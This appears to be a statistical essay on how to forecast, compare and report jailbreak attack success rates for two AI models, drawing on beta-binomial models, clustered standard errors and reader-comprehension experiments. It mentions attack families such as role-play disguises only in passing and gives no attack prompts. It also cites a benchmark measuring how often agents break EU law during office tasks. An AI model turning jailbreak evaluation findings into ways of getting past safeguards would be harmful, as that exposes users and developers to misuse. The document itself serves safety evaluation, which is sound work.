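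With ten new prompts, the difference is large. The first analyst gives an 8.7% chance that all ten attacks fail and the second gives 2.9%. They agree that 3 successes out of 10 is the average result, but she has to allow for the possibility that the model is much more robust than it looked, in which case ten failures in a row would be unsurprising. (These are ten different prompts from the population. Ten attempts at one prompt would be a different calculation, because prompts vary in how well they work.)

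The formula behind these numbers is the beta-binomial distribution. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use it for jailbreak attacks. Someone who starts with a Beta(α, β) prior and sees k successes in n tries has a Beta(α + k, β + n − k) posterior, and the chance of j successes in m further tries is

C(m, j) × B(j + α′, m − j + β′) / B(α′, β′),

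where α′ and β′ are the two posterior numbers, C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tries out of m, and B is the beta function. Setting m = 1 and j = 1 reduces this to α′/(α′ + β′), the posterior mean.

### A batch of new prompts

The natural quantity to forecast for A and B is G, the number of times A will fail minus the number of times B will fail in the next m prompts. G is the sum of m paired differences like those in the significance test, each with a variance of about 0.2336.

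If the analyst knew the rates exactly, the variance of G would be 0.2336m, because independent variances add up. But she doesn't know the true gap between the rates. Her posterior for it has a variance of about 0.2336/400, the square of the paired standard error of 2.42 points. An error in the estimated gap affects all m prompts in the same direction, so it is multiplied by m, and its variance by m². By the law of total variance,

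Var(G) ≈ 0.2336m + 0.2336m²/400.

The first term is outcome variability and the second is parameter uncertainty. They are equal when m, the number of new prompts, is 400, the same as the number already tested. (With the four imaginary prompts from the flat prior, the exact figure is 404.) Parameter uncertainty makes up about 5% of the variance for 20 new prompts, 20% for 100, and 71% for 1,000.

An analyst can turn this into forecasts by simulation. She draws one set of four rates from the posterior, draws m prompts using those rates, records which model failed more often, and repeats this many thousands of times. To see what parameter uncertainty adds, she does the same with the four rates fixed at their posterior means. The results for A and B are:

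| New prompts | A fails more often | Tie | B fails more often | A fails more often, with fixed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.8% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 93.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | over 99.99% |

A company that tests both models on 20 new prompts has almost a one in three chance of seeing B do as badly as A or worse. That result shouldn't cast doubt on the original test. Even with 100 prompts, B's observed rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points worse than A's to about 19 points better.

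For small batches, treating the observed rates as exact is fairly safe. With 1,000 prompts, however, it changes the chance that A doesn't fail more often from about 1 in 350 to less than 1 in a million. The error gets worse as the batch grows, because the forecast that A will fail more often approaches 100%. If the analyst allows for uncertainty about the rates, the forecast can't exceed 99.95%, since the model with the higher true rate will almost certainly fail more often in a huge batch, and she is only 99.95% sure that this model is A.

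### Repeating the whole test

The replication probability is the chance that the gap will again be statistically significant in the same direction if another team repeats the test with 400 new prompts from the same population. It is lower than many people would guess from a p-value of 0.001.

Senn gives the formulas in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* (2002), a reply to an earlier article by Steven Goodman. With a flat prior, the forecast for the gap in a second study is a normal distribution centered on the first study's gap. Its variance is the sum of the two studies' squared standard errors, one for the uncertainty about the true gap and one for the luck of the second sample. When the studies are the same size, the replication probability is

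Φ((z − 1.96)/√2),

where z comes from the first study and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. For A and B, z is 3.31, so the replication probability is 83%. There is about a 16% chance that A will again fail more often but not by a significant margin, and a 1% chance that B will.

A standard power calculation gives a higher figure, 91%, because it treats the observed gap of 8 points as the true gap, which removes the √2.

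If the first study only just reaches significance, with a p-value of 0.05, the formula gives a replication probability of exactly 50%. Goodman presented this figure as a sign that p-values overstate the evidence. Senn accepts the calculation but argues that this probability is a poor measure of the strength of evidence, because it depends on the size of a study that nobody has run yet. For A and B, the chance of a significant result would be only 39% if the repeat used 100 prompts and 98% if it used 1,600, although the evidence from the original 400 prompts is the same either way.

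Senn also points out that a repeat of the same size always has a 50% chance of producing a result at least as strong as the first. He argues that this is reasonable, because if the analyst could count on new data to strengthen the case for A being more vulnerable, she should already be more confident than she is. Someone who is coherent and 99.95% sure today expects, on average, to be 99.95% sure after further testing, though any single repeat may raise or lower her confidence.

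There is about a 1% chance that B fails more often than A in the second test alone, but only about a 1 in 700,000 chance that it does so in the two tests combined. If B does fail more often in the second test, the team should pool the data from both tests before concluding that the first was wrong.

The weak point in all these figures is the flat prior, which treats enormous gaps as being as plausible as small ones. In *How large should the next study be?*, Van Zwet and Goodman (2022) replaced it with information from more than 40,000 clinical trials. They found that a result with p = 0.05 had less than a 30% chance of reaching significance again, compared with 50% under a flat prior. A result with p = 0.005 had a 50% chance, compared with 73%. The chances were lower because most of the effects in those trials were modest, so a significant result was often partly luck.

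Whether this applies to A and B depends on how large the gaps between AI models usually are. If they resemble the effects in clinical trials, the chance of replication is probably between 50% and 83%. But gaps in red-team tests can be far larger than most medical effects. NIST, for example, reported 94% for DeepSeek's models and 8% for US reference models. Where such gaps are common, the flat prior may not be overoptimistic. An evaluator with a long record of past comparisons could use that record as the prior instead of guessing.

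### The probability of superiority

Researchers in medicine and psychology often express a difference between two groups as a probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, counting a tie as half. This measure also seems natural for red-team results because it describes individual outcomes rather than averages.

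People easily mistake the probability of superiority for the share of people a treatment helps. Hofman and colleagues, who used it in their experiments, describe it in one hypothesis as the probability that "undergoing the treatment provides a benefit over a control condition". That would require comparing each person's result under treatment with the same person's result without it, whereas the probability of superiority compares two different people. It was still the right number for the game in their experiments, where participants competed against a separate opponent.

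Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, criticize another article for the same mistake. That article discussed a trial in which patients on a weight-loss drug ended up one pound lighter, on average, than patients on a placebo. A random patient on the drug had a 48.6% chance of weighing more than a random patient on the placebo, and the article concluded that 48.6% of patients got worse on the drug. But the drug could have made every patient one pound lighter, in which case the 48.6% only reflects how much people's weights vary.

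If A and B each get a separate random prompt, the chance that A fails and B doesn't is 0.30 × 0.78, or 23.4%, and the chance of the reverse is 15.4%. If they get the same prompt, the chances are 16% and 8%. Anyone who multiplied the published rates would expect the models to differ on 39% of prompts, but they actually differ on 24%.

The difference between the two chances, however, is 8 points either way. This is true of any yes-or-no result. With the same prompt, it is the identity behind McNemar's test, where the prompts that beat both models cancel. With different prompts, the chance that both models fail cancels in the same way:

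α_A(1 − α_B) − α_B(1 − α_A) = α_A − α_B.

The probability of superiority, with ties counted as half, is therefore ½ + (α_A − α_B)/2 in both cases. For A and B it is 54%. Lu, Zhang and Ding (2019) note the same identity for treatments with two possible outcomes in *Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes*. By this identity, if A has the higher rate, it must also fail alone more often than B.

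### Graded harm scores can reverse the comparison

This guarantee disappears when the judge gives a score for how harmful each response is. The statistician David Hand showed in 1992 that one treatment can look better when researchers compare different patients, even though most patients would do better on the other. Greenland and colleagues give a small example with three equally common kinds of patient. Here are their numbers as harm scores for three prompts, with higher scores being worse:

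| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | A |

B gave the more harmful response on two of the three prompts, but A looks worse by both average score and probability of superiority. A's average is 4, against B's 3. If each of A's scores is paired with each of B's, A's is higher in six of the nine pairs, so the probability of superiority is 67%.

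Both comparisons are correct. B is usually slightly worse, and A is occasionally much worse. Which model is safer depends on how bad a 6 is compared with a 3 or a 5.

A reversal can happen with only three grades (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance). Suppose A and B are tested on 10 prompts. On 3 of them, A refuses and B partially complies. On another 3, A partially complies and B fully complies. On the last 4, A fully complies and B refuses. A then has 4 full compliances to B's 3 and 3 refusals to B's 4, so any comparison of the totals favors B, even though B did worse than A on 6 of the 10 prompts.

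Lu and colleagues derived formulas for the limits of such a result when only the totals are available. By these formulas, the share of these 10 prompts on which A does worse, minus the share on which B does worse, could range from −20 to +40 percentage points. A reader with only the totals could not tell which model did worse on most prompts.

Medical researchers usually face such limits because a patient who has received one treatment can't then receive the other under the same conditions. Red-teamers can give the same prompt to both models and count how often each one does worse. They can also repeat the prompt. Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model, unlike a person, can answer the same question any number of times with no memory of its earlier answers.

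Trying a prompt more than once on each model helps to show which is more vulnerable to it. If a prompt has a 50% chance of success against each of models A and B, a single try on each has a 25% chance of succeeding only against A and the same chance of succeeding only against B.

### A new response to an old prompt

The forecasts so far have all been about new prompts from the same population as the 400. But attackers also copy jailbreaks from public collections, so a company may want to know how often a particular old prompt will work on its model. That forecast has to allow for randomness in the responses but not in the choice of prompts. Wang compares this to a driving test whose questions are published in advance.

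Such a forecast requires an estimate of each prompt's own success probability. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate Beta distribution for each prompt, updated after each response. The method also gives probabilities for summaries that can't be read from an ASR, such as how many of the prompts a model refuses at least 95% of the time, or how often it refuses the prompt that works best against it.

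One response per prompt is far too little to predict whether it will work again. An analyst who starts from a flat prior and sees a prompt succeed on its only try has a 95% interval for its success probability that runs from 16% to 99%. She can do better by using the results from the other prompts, but then her forecast depends on how much the prompts vary in effectiveness. Each of the 120 prompts that succeeded against A has a 30% chance of succeeding again if all prompts are equally effective, but all 120 will succeed again if some prompts always work and the rest never do.

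Wang's results suggest something in between. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of coding, math and other skills, many with several answers per question. For a model with average accuracy p, a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution described the spread of success probabilities across questions well. This distribution is U-shaped, so the model nearly always or nearly never gets many of the questions right. If attacks on A followed the same pattern with p = 0.30, a prompt that succeeded once would have a 65% chance of succeeding again, and a prompt that failed once would have a 15% chance of then succeeding. But Wang studied only whether models answer correctly, and models may well refuse more consistently than they solve math problems.

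In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how consistently four small open models refused 876 harmful requests. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the usual randomness in the model's choice of words, 13% to 24% of requests got more than one label in five tries, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all the randomness, 5% to 12% still did. Some of these changes in label came from the judge, not the model.

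For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at a temperature of 1 matched the verdict from repeated sampling 90% of the time. But about 83% of the model's responses across all settings were refusals, so always guessing "refusal" would also have been right most of the time. The inconsistency was concentrated in certain subjects, affecting nearly 90% of requests involving copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen used undisguised requests. Adversarial prompts are meant to push a model toward the point where it might comply, so their results could vary more from one try to the next.

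Kher and colleagues found less variation when they ran 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench on GPT-4o mini. The model's refusal behavior was the same for nearly all of them. Their method chooses which prompt to try next, which cut the number of responses needed by more than 40% on three other benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, it had little advantage over trying every prompt equally often.

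These differences affect how closely a rerun of the same 400 prompts would match the first test. If the responses were completely consistent, the gap between A and B would be exactly 8 points again. If both models followed Wang's U-shaped pattern, randomness in the responses would account for about 82% of the paired variance, and the new gap would typically differ from the old one by about 3.1 points, nearly as much as the 3.4 points expected with 400 new prompts. Under that pattern, asking each old prompt many times could make the comparison much more precise. For the skill tests he studied, Wang found that randomness in the responses usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions did.

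### A new prompt of the same kind

The forecasts apply only to new prompts of the same kind as the 400, meaning prompts that the same process could have produced, with the same sort of base requests, the same disguises and the same people or models writing them.

It also matters whether the new prompt comes with a new base request. If the 400 prompts were really 40 base requests with 10 wordings each, the ordinary standard errors would be too small. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation within each group. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test where many questions shared a passage, and nearly twice as large on a set of math problems translated into ten languages.

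If clustering doubled the standard error for A and B, the 400 prompts would give as much information as 100 independent ones. The forecast for one new prompt would hardly change, because it depends only on the averages. But the parameter part of the variance would be four times as large, so it would equal the outcome part at a batch of 100 prompts instead of 400. For 1,000 new prompts, each with its own base request, the chance that A fails more often would drop from 99.7% to about 94%. The chance that A has the higher underlying failure rate would be about 95%.

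### A new kind of attack

The posterior gives no information about attacks outside the population. If all 400 prompts used role-play, the 99.95% applies only to role-play, and we need another reason to think that A and B would rank the same way on encoded requests. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that the distributions they fit to jailbreak results describe one set of harmful requests under one combination of attacker, model and judge, and may change if the requests do.

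Medicine has the same problem. Greenland and colleagues mention the common complaint that drug effects in randomized trials are a poor guide to effects in ordinary practice. They find this unsurprising, since trials have strict rules about who can take part and doctors then prescribe the drug to many people who would not have qualified. A larger trial under the same rules would not fix this, just as testing another 40,000 role-play prompts would not show how a model responds to other kinds of prompts.

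Testing more kinds of attack helps. Suppose the 400 prompts consisted of 50 from each of eight kinds of disguise, and A had the higher ASR on seven of the eight. If the analyst treats the kinds as a random sample and starts from a flat prior, her probability that A will have the higher ASR on a ninth kind is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%. That is much lower than 99.95%, because her sample for this forecast is eight kinds, not 400 prompts.

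Even 80% may be too confident, because new kinds of attack are not a random sample of all possible kinds. Attackers look for new kinds because the old ones have stopped working, and they keep the ones that succeed against the models they care about. If most attackers concentrate on B because it has more users, the next successful disguise is more likely to work on B. Developers also train their models against attacks that have become public, so A's weakness to the tested disguises may be gone by the time a new one appears. Comparisons of current models across several kinds of attack give some evidence of how often rankings change, which cannot be calculated from a test of a single kind.

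## Experiments on how readers misread the uncertainty

An analyst can be almost certain that model A is more vulnerable than model B and still expect only about 16 of the next 100 prompts to succeed against A but not B. Many readers of the same result would probably expect a much more lopsided outcome. The evidence for this comes from experiments on how people read scientific results in general, and none of them used AI evaluations.

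### The boulder game

Hofman and colleagues told participants that they were athletes in a contest to slide a boulder across ice. Their opponent, Blorg, was equally skilled, and whoever slid a boulder farther would win 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid farther on average, while Blorg had to use a standard one. After seeing a graph comparing the two boulders, participants stated the most they would pay for the rental and estimated how often they would win with it.

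The standard boulder slid 100 meters on average and the special one 104. The standard deviation was 15.3 meters for each boulder, much larger than the 4-meter difference between the averages, so a contestant with the special boulder would win only 57% of the time (its probability of superiority). For someone who cares only about the average payoff, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 57% is worth 7% of the prize, or 17.5 Ice Dollars.

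The graphs summarized 1,000 slides of each boulder. Every participant saw a dot for each boulder's average with an error bar around it. For some participants, the bars showed 95% confidence intervals for the averages, which ran from about 99 to 101 meters for the standard boulder and from 103 to 105 for the special one, so they didn't overlap. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which use the standard deviation instead of the standard error and show where individual slides land. These ran from about 70 to 130 meters and from 74 to 134, so they overlapped almost completely.

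Hofman and colleagues recruited 2,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and removed 49 who had taken part in a pilot. Of the remaining 2,351, they analyzed the 1,743 who correctly said that they would win half the time with a standard boulder. The results were similar when they included the other 608.

| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct answer |
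|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Average willingness to pay (Ice Dollars) | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Willingness to pay when the caption described both intervals | 72 | 54 | 17.5 |

Both groups were too optimistic, but the group that saw confidence intervals was much further off. The high payments in that group roughly match its estimates, since an 86% chance of winning would make the boulder worth 90 Ice Dollars. In principle, these participants could have calculated the spread of individual slides by multiplying the error bars by about 32, the square root of 1,000, but Hofman and colleagues expected even sophisticated readers to find that difficult.

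### Wider axes and animated slides

The confidence intervals looked far apart partly because the vertical axis covered only a few meters, so rescaling the graph might help. In a second experiment with 2,400 recruits, Hofman and colleagues showed some participants the same intervals on an axis stretched to cover the full range of individual slides. Others saw an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder, 2.5 times a second, so they could see how often the special boulder won.

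Participants who saw the ordinary confidence intervals were willing to pay 88 Ice Dollars on average. Stretching the axis reduced this to 70, while prediction intervals reduced it to 52 and the animation to 49. Stretching the axis had much less effect on people's estimates of their chance of winning, which stayed well above those of the prediction-interval and animation groups.

Some participants got a better special boulder, which averaged 116 meters and would win 76% of the time. Its true chance of winning was 19 points higher than the weaker boulder's, but among people who saw confidence intervals, the average estimate was only 3 points higher. Many of their estimates had little room to rise, because the most common estimates for the weaker boulder were already close to 100%. In the other two groups, the average estimate was 10 points higher.

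Participants also placed 100 virtual balls in bins to show where they thought 100 slides of each boulder would land. Every group got the averages about right. But people who had seen confidence intervals, on either axis, placed the balls too close together, with an average standard deviation of about 11 meters instead of 15.3. The other groups spread them slightly too widely, at about 17.5 meters. This is the most direct evidence that readers of confidence intervals understand the average but underestimate how much individual results vary.

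### Correcting the impression with a sentence

*Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) used the same game to test written descriptions in four experiments with nearly 5,000 people. The first compared five descriptions of the special boulder, from the vaguest, a statement that it slid farther on average, to the most detailed, a graph with confidence intervals. Participants overestimated the chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points with all five descriptions, and they did worst with the graph, estimating around 90% on average. People who read only that the boulder slid "4% further" did considerably better, even though they had less information.

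The graph also produced the largest errors in willingness to pay, but they weren't significantly larger than those from the vague statement. People who got the vague statement couldn't calculate the right answer, so their error shows what readers assume when nobody tells them the size of an effect.

In the second experiment, 1,800 people saw the confidence-interval graph and gave their answers. Most then received one more piece of information, and everyone could revise their answers. Telling participants that if they played 100 times with the special boulder, they "would expect to win 57 times" helped most, reducing the error in willingness to pay by 53% on average. Two other additions did about as well, given the statistical uncertainty. One gave the range in which 95% of slides would land, and the other compared the boulders to the heights of randomly chosen 16-year-old and 15-year-old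 American women. Calling the difference "small" helped least. People who received no new information mostly kept their original answers.

Combining the count of wins with any of the other descriptions brought no further improvement. The count also helped people who had started from a description other than the graph, but it didn't fully correct participants' impressions. Even after revising, they would still pay far more than 17.5 Ice Dollars on average.

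These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, where a caption describing both intervals reduced the payments only from 80 to 72. That caption contained much the same information as the 95% range that worked well for Kim and colleagues. The presentation probably explains the difference. Kim and colleagues put the new information on a separate screen and asked people to reconsider, whereas the caption accompanied a graph that gave the opposite impression. An evaluator who adds a correct sentence in small print under a misleading graph should therefore expect less than the 53%.

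### Whether experts do better

The boulder experiments tested laypeople, who may have little experience with error bars. Zhang and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track university faculty. They preregistered all three, committing to their plans before collecting the data. Participants saw the same findings in graphs that showed the precision of the averages, the variation in individual outcomes, or both. They then answered questions about how large and how important the findings were.

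Experts who saw only the precision of the averages significantly overestimated the effects of treatments. Those who also saw how much individual outcomes varied were more accurate, and their other impressions of the results were about the same on average. This finding is some reassurance for evaluators who worry that showing this variation will lead readers to dismiss a real difference.

Hofman and Goldstein co-wrote all three papers, and two of the papers use the same boulder game, so they are not three independent confirmations. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) offers some support from a different task, in which people looked at charts of social outcomes for different groups. Participants agreed more strongly with explanations that attributed a group's results to the people in it when the charts showed only averages than when prediction intervals showed how much outcomes varied within each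 group.

An earlier study had found that animations led to more accurate estimates than prediction intervals, but Hofman and colleagues found no such advantage in the boulder experiments. Their result may not generalize. They suspect that their procedure helped people avoid errors, because participants first estimated their chances with the standard boulder, which probably made it obvious that the answer for the special one had to be above 50%.

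### When the variation matters

*Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a blog post responding to Zhang and colleagues, accepts that people, including experts, mistake certainty about averages for certainty about predictions. But it questions how useful a measure of predictive uncertainty is for making decisions.

The boulder game shows why this is a reasonable question. The variation between slides mattered in that game because the winner took the whole prize. If the contest had paid one Ice Dollar per meter, the special boulder would have been worth 4 Ice Dollars no matter how much the slides varied. Kim and colleagues list the winner-takes-all prize among the limitations of their study.

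Harm from adversarial prompts often adds up with each successful attack. Suppose a company expects a million independent attacks like those in the test of A and B. If the true gap is 8 percentage points, choosing A over B would result in about 80,000 more successful attacks. Chance variation from prompt to prompt would typically change that number by only about 500, so the company can base its decision on the average success rates.

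Outcome variability matters more to people who will see only a few results, like the company that tries both models on 20 new prompts. It also matters when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, because then the question is whether any do succeed.

### What carries over to attack success rates

The boulder experiments measured distances, while a red-team test usually records only whether each attack succeeded, which changes what readers can get wrong. Readers can't tell from the average distance how much the slides vary, but they can tell from an ASR of 30% that 70% of the attacks failed. Anyone who knows that A's ASR is 30% and still expects most new prompts to succeed against A but not B has made a logical error, since those prompts are only some of the ones that succeed against A.

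So readers who look at both percentages may be less prone to the illusion than the participants in the boulder game. But many people see only a headline that A is "significantly more vulnerable" than B, which is closer to Kim and colleagues' vague statement about the boulder. Others see a bar chart with an axis that starts at 20%.

The small gap between A and B is another reason for concern. Hofman and colleagues found the largest errors for the smaller of their two effects, in which the averages differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap between A and B is statistically clear but even smaller, at about 0.18 standard deviations.

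The best graphs from the experiments can't simply be copied, because each attack either succeeds or fails. A 95% prediction interval for one attack on A, calculated as in the boulder game, would run from −60% to 120%, which is meaningless for such an outcome. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends plotting individual points without the average, so that readers can't reduce the results to one number, but 400 successes and failures would form two clumps of dots. Counts are the natural alternative, and they resemble the sentence that worked best for Kim and colleagues.

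### Two ways to report the test of A and B

A conventional report would give the rates with their confidence intervals:

> Attacks succeeded on 30% of prompts against model A (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 34.5%) and on 22% against model B (17.9% to 26.1%). The 8-point difference is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.7 points, p = 0.001).

Everything in this report is correct, but readers could misunderstand it in opposite ways. Some will take "significant" to mean that A nearly always does worse. Others will notice that the two models' intervals overlap slightly, between 25.5% and 26.1%, and conclude that the models don't really differ, a mistake that Hofman and colleagues describe as common. The overlap doesn't contradict the significance test, which uses the interval for the difference.

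A report that shows both kinds of uncertainty could read:

> Of 400 adversarial prompts, 30% succeeded against model A and 22% against model B. The difference is 8 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.7), so A is very probably more vulnerable to prompts of this kind. Out of 100 new prompts of the same kind, about 14 would be expected to succeed against both models, 16 against only A, 8 against only B and 62 against neither. Because results vary between batches, A could plausibly have anywhere from 3 fewer successful attacks than B to 19 more in a given batch of 100.

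The four counts come from the predictive probabilities calculated earlier. The last sentence is there because readers could otherwise make the same mistake about the counts and expect 16 and 8 in every batch.

The report should give all four counts. From only the 16 and the 8, readers would learn that A fails alone twice as often as B, but not that the models will probably get the same result on 76 of the 100 prompts. The probability of superiority, 54%, would be even less helpful because it doesn't show the ties. If the report includes a graph, a grid of 100 squares in four colors could show the counts as prominently as error bars show the rates.

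The second version also includes a forecast for new prompts, so testers who use it must define "the same kind." Those who can't define and defend a prompt population should leave out the forecast and report the four counts for the 400 prompts they used.

Kim and colleagues' sentence gave participants one number to remember, and four may be harder to absorb. Evaluators could check this by giving each version to randomly chosen readers and asking how many of the next 100 prompts will succeed against A but not B. Readers of the second version could copy the 16, so evaluators should also ask a question the report doesn't answer directly, such as how often B would do at least as well as A in a batch of 20 prompts. The correct answer is about 83%.

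## Simulations and repeated runs that check the error bars

Both suggested reports on models A and B include 95% confidence intervals, and readers have to trust that such intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. The actual percentage is called the intervals' coverage. Nobody can check coverage on a single red-team test, because the true attack success probability is unknown. Researchers instead simulate tests with a true rate they set themselves, or repeat the same test and measure how much the results vary. Most have studied tests of skills such as math, coding and reading. Some safety data exists, but very little of it comes from disguised attacks.

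### Coverage in small tests

Bowyer and colleagues simulated a model answering 3, 10, 30 or 100 independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and generated 200 sets of results for each rate and number of questions, 80,000 in all. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate.

With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly drawing random samples of the results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

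The 92.5% is an average over all possible true rates, and coverage is much lower for a model that resists nearly every attack. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts will have no successful attacks 37% of the time, and the ordinary interval will contain the true rate in only 63% of tests. For rates like those of A and B, measured on 400 prompts, coverage is close to 95%.

### When no attack succeeds

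The ordinary formula doesn't work when every attack fails. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when the observed rate p is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, 100 failed attacks would prove that no attack of this kind can succeed. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a math contest with 15. Other intervals extended below 0% or above 100%.

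The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error differently. The ordinary method calculates it once, from the observed rate. Wilson's method goes through every possible true rate, calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result is within 1.96 of those standard errors. With no successes in 100 prompts, a true rate of 2% stays in, because its standard error is 1.4 points and the observed 0% is only 1.4 standard errors away. A true rate of 5% drops out, because 0% is 2.3 standard errors away. The limits have a simple formula:

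(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The center of this interval is about where the observed rate would be after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

The Bayesian alternative uses the same kind of posterior as the earlier forecasts. With a flat prior and k successes in n prompts, the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

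| Successful attacks | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval | Beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 88 of 400 (model B) | 17.9% to 26.1% | 18.2% to 26.3% | 18.2% to 26.3% |

The lower limit of 0.03% is an artifact of cutting 2.5% off both ends of the posterior. When there are no successes, it makes more sense to cut all 5% off the top, which gives an interval from 0% to 2.9%.

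So a developer whose model resisted all 100 attacks can say that the attack success probability is probably below 3% or 4%. That may not be very reassuring, because under the flat prior each new prompt of the same kind has about a 1% chance of succeeding, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 will succeed.

In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both had about the right coverage, even in small tests. But the setup favored the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew the rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the ordinary method. Wilson's method assumes no prior, so its success is more convincing. Neither method works perfectly at every rate. If the true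 rate is 1%, both intervals contain it in 92% of tests of 100 prompts, compared with 63% for the ordinary method.

### Small comparisons of two models

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated pairs of models, first with unrelated results and then with both models answering the same questions. In the paired simulations, they usually made the two models' results positively correlated. In small tests, the ordinary intervals again contained the true gap too rarely, whether or not they accounted for the pairing. Bayesian intervals did well, including a simpler version that ignored the pairing.

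The ordinary paired interval can mislead when one model resists every prompt. If one model resists all 100 prompts in a test and the other fails on 5, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.06, because only five prompts are discordant and five fair coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. Yet the ordinary interval for the gap runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero and makes the difference look significant. If both models resist all 100 prompts, the interval has zero width, and a careless evaluator could report that the models are exactly equally safe.

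The comparison of A and B uses 400 prompts, 96 of them discordant, which is more than enough to avoid this problem. Its ordinary and Bayesian intervals are almost identical.

### Many wordings of one base request

All of these intervals assume that prompts are independent, but red teams often write many prompts from each base request. Suppose ten prompts are disguised requests for a phishing website. If only B's developer trained its model heavily against phishing, B will probably resist most of the ten, and several may succeed against A alone. After the first few wordings, the rest add little information, so testing more wordings of one request can't make up for leaving out other kinds of crime.

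If the 400 prompts were 40 base requests in 10 wordings each, the size of the problem would depend on the correlation between the paired differences (+1, 0 or −1) of two wordings of the same request. For groups of m prompts with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of 3.7. Its standard error therefore grows by √3.7, from 2.42 to 4.65 points, and z falls from 3.3 to about 1.7. The 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 17.1 points, so the difference is no longer significant. The 400 prompts give only as much information as 108 independent ones. Any correlation above about 0.2 would make the result insignificant.

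Testers don't have to guess the correlation, because they can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the results. Miller gives the formula for a paired comparison:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (D_ic − D̄) )² ),

where D_ic is the paired difference on wording i of base request c and D̄ is the average difference. For each base request, the tester adds up how far its wordings are from the average and then squares the total. The ordinary formula squares each wording's deviation first and then adds them up. If all ten wordings of a request beat only A, each deviates from the average by 0.92. Squaring them separately gives a total of 8.5, and squaring their sum gives 84.6, so the request counts ten times as much toward the variance. If the wordings' deviations are unrelated, they tend to cancel within each request and the two formulas give about the same answer.

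Miller's measurements show how much the correction can vary between tests. The threefold increase mentioned earlier came from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On another reading test, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the clustered standard error was only 1.10 times the ordinary one. For the math problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. That test resembles 40 base requests in 10 wordings, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the correlation when comparing A and B. But Miller's ratios apply to the score of one model, and the correlation between paired differences could be higher or lower.

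Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide the closest safety data in *EU-Agent-Bench*, which measures how often AI agents break EU law while carrying out ordinary office requests. They wrote 60 requests, expanded them to 600 with reworded versions, and ran each one ten times. For six of the seven models, the clustered intervals were 2.5 to 3 times as wide as the ordinary ones. For the seventh, the published table lists the same interval twice, probably by mistake. With ten versions of each request, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The correlations are higher than Miller's partly because averaging ten runs of each version removes most of the randomness in the responses.

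Qwen3 8B acted legally in 52.7% of that benchmark's runs and Kimi K2 in 45.4%. If we treat the two models' runs as separate samples, the difference is statistically significant with the ordinary standard errors (z of about 3.4) but not with the clustered ones (z of about 1.3). A paired analysis might still find a difference, but it can't be done from the published intervals. The benchmark's requests were also innocent, and disguised attacks may vary more in effectiveness from one wording to the next.

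Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every size, though it again had the advantage of assuming the same distributions that generated the data. The clustered formula also misses correlations between prompts built from different base requests. If the testers applied the same ten disguises to all 40 requests, a disguise that works unusually well on A would affect 40 prompts, one from each request.

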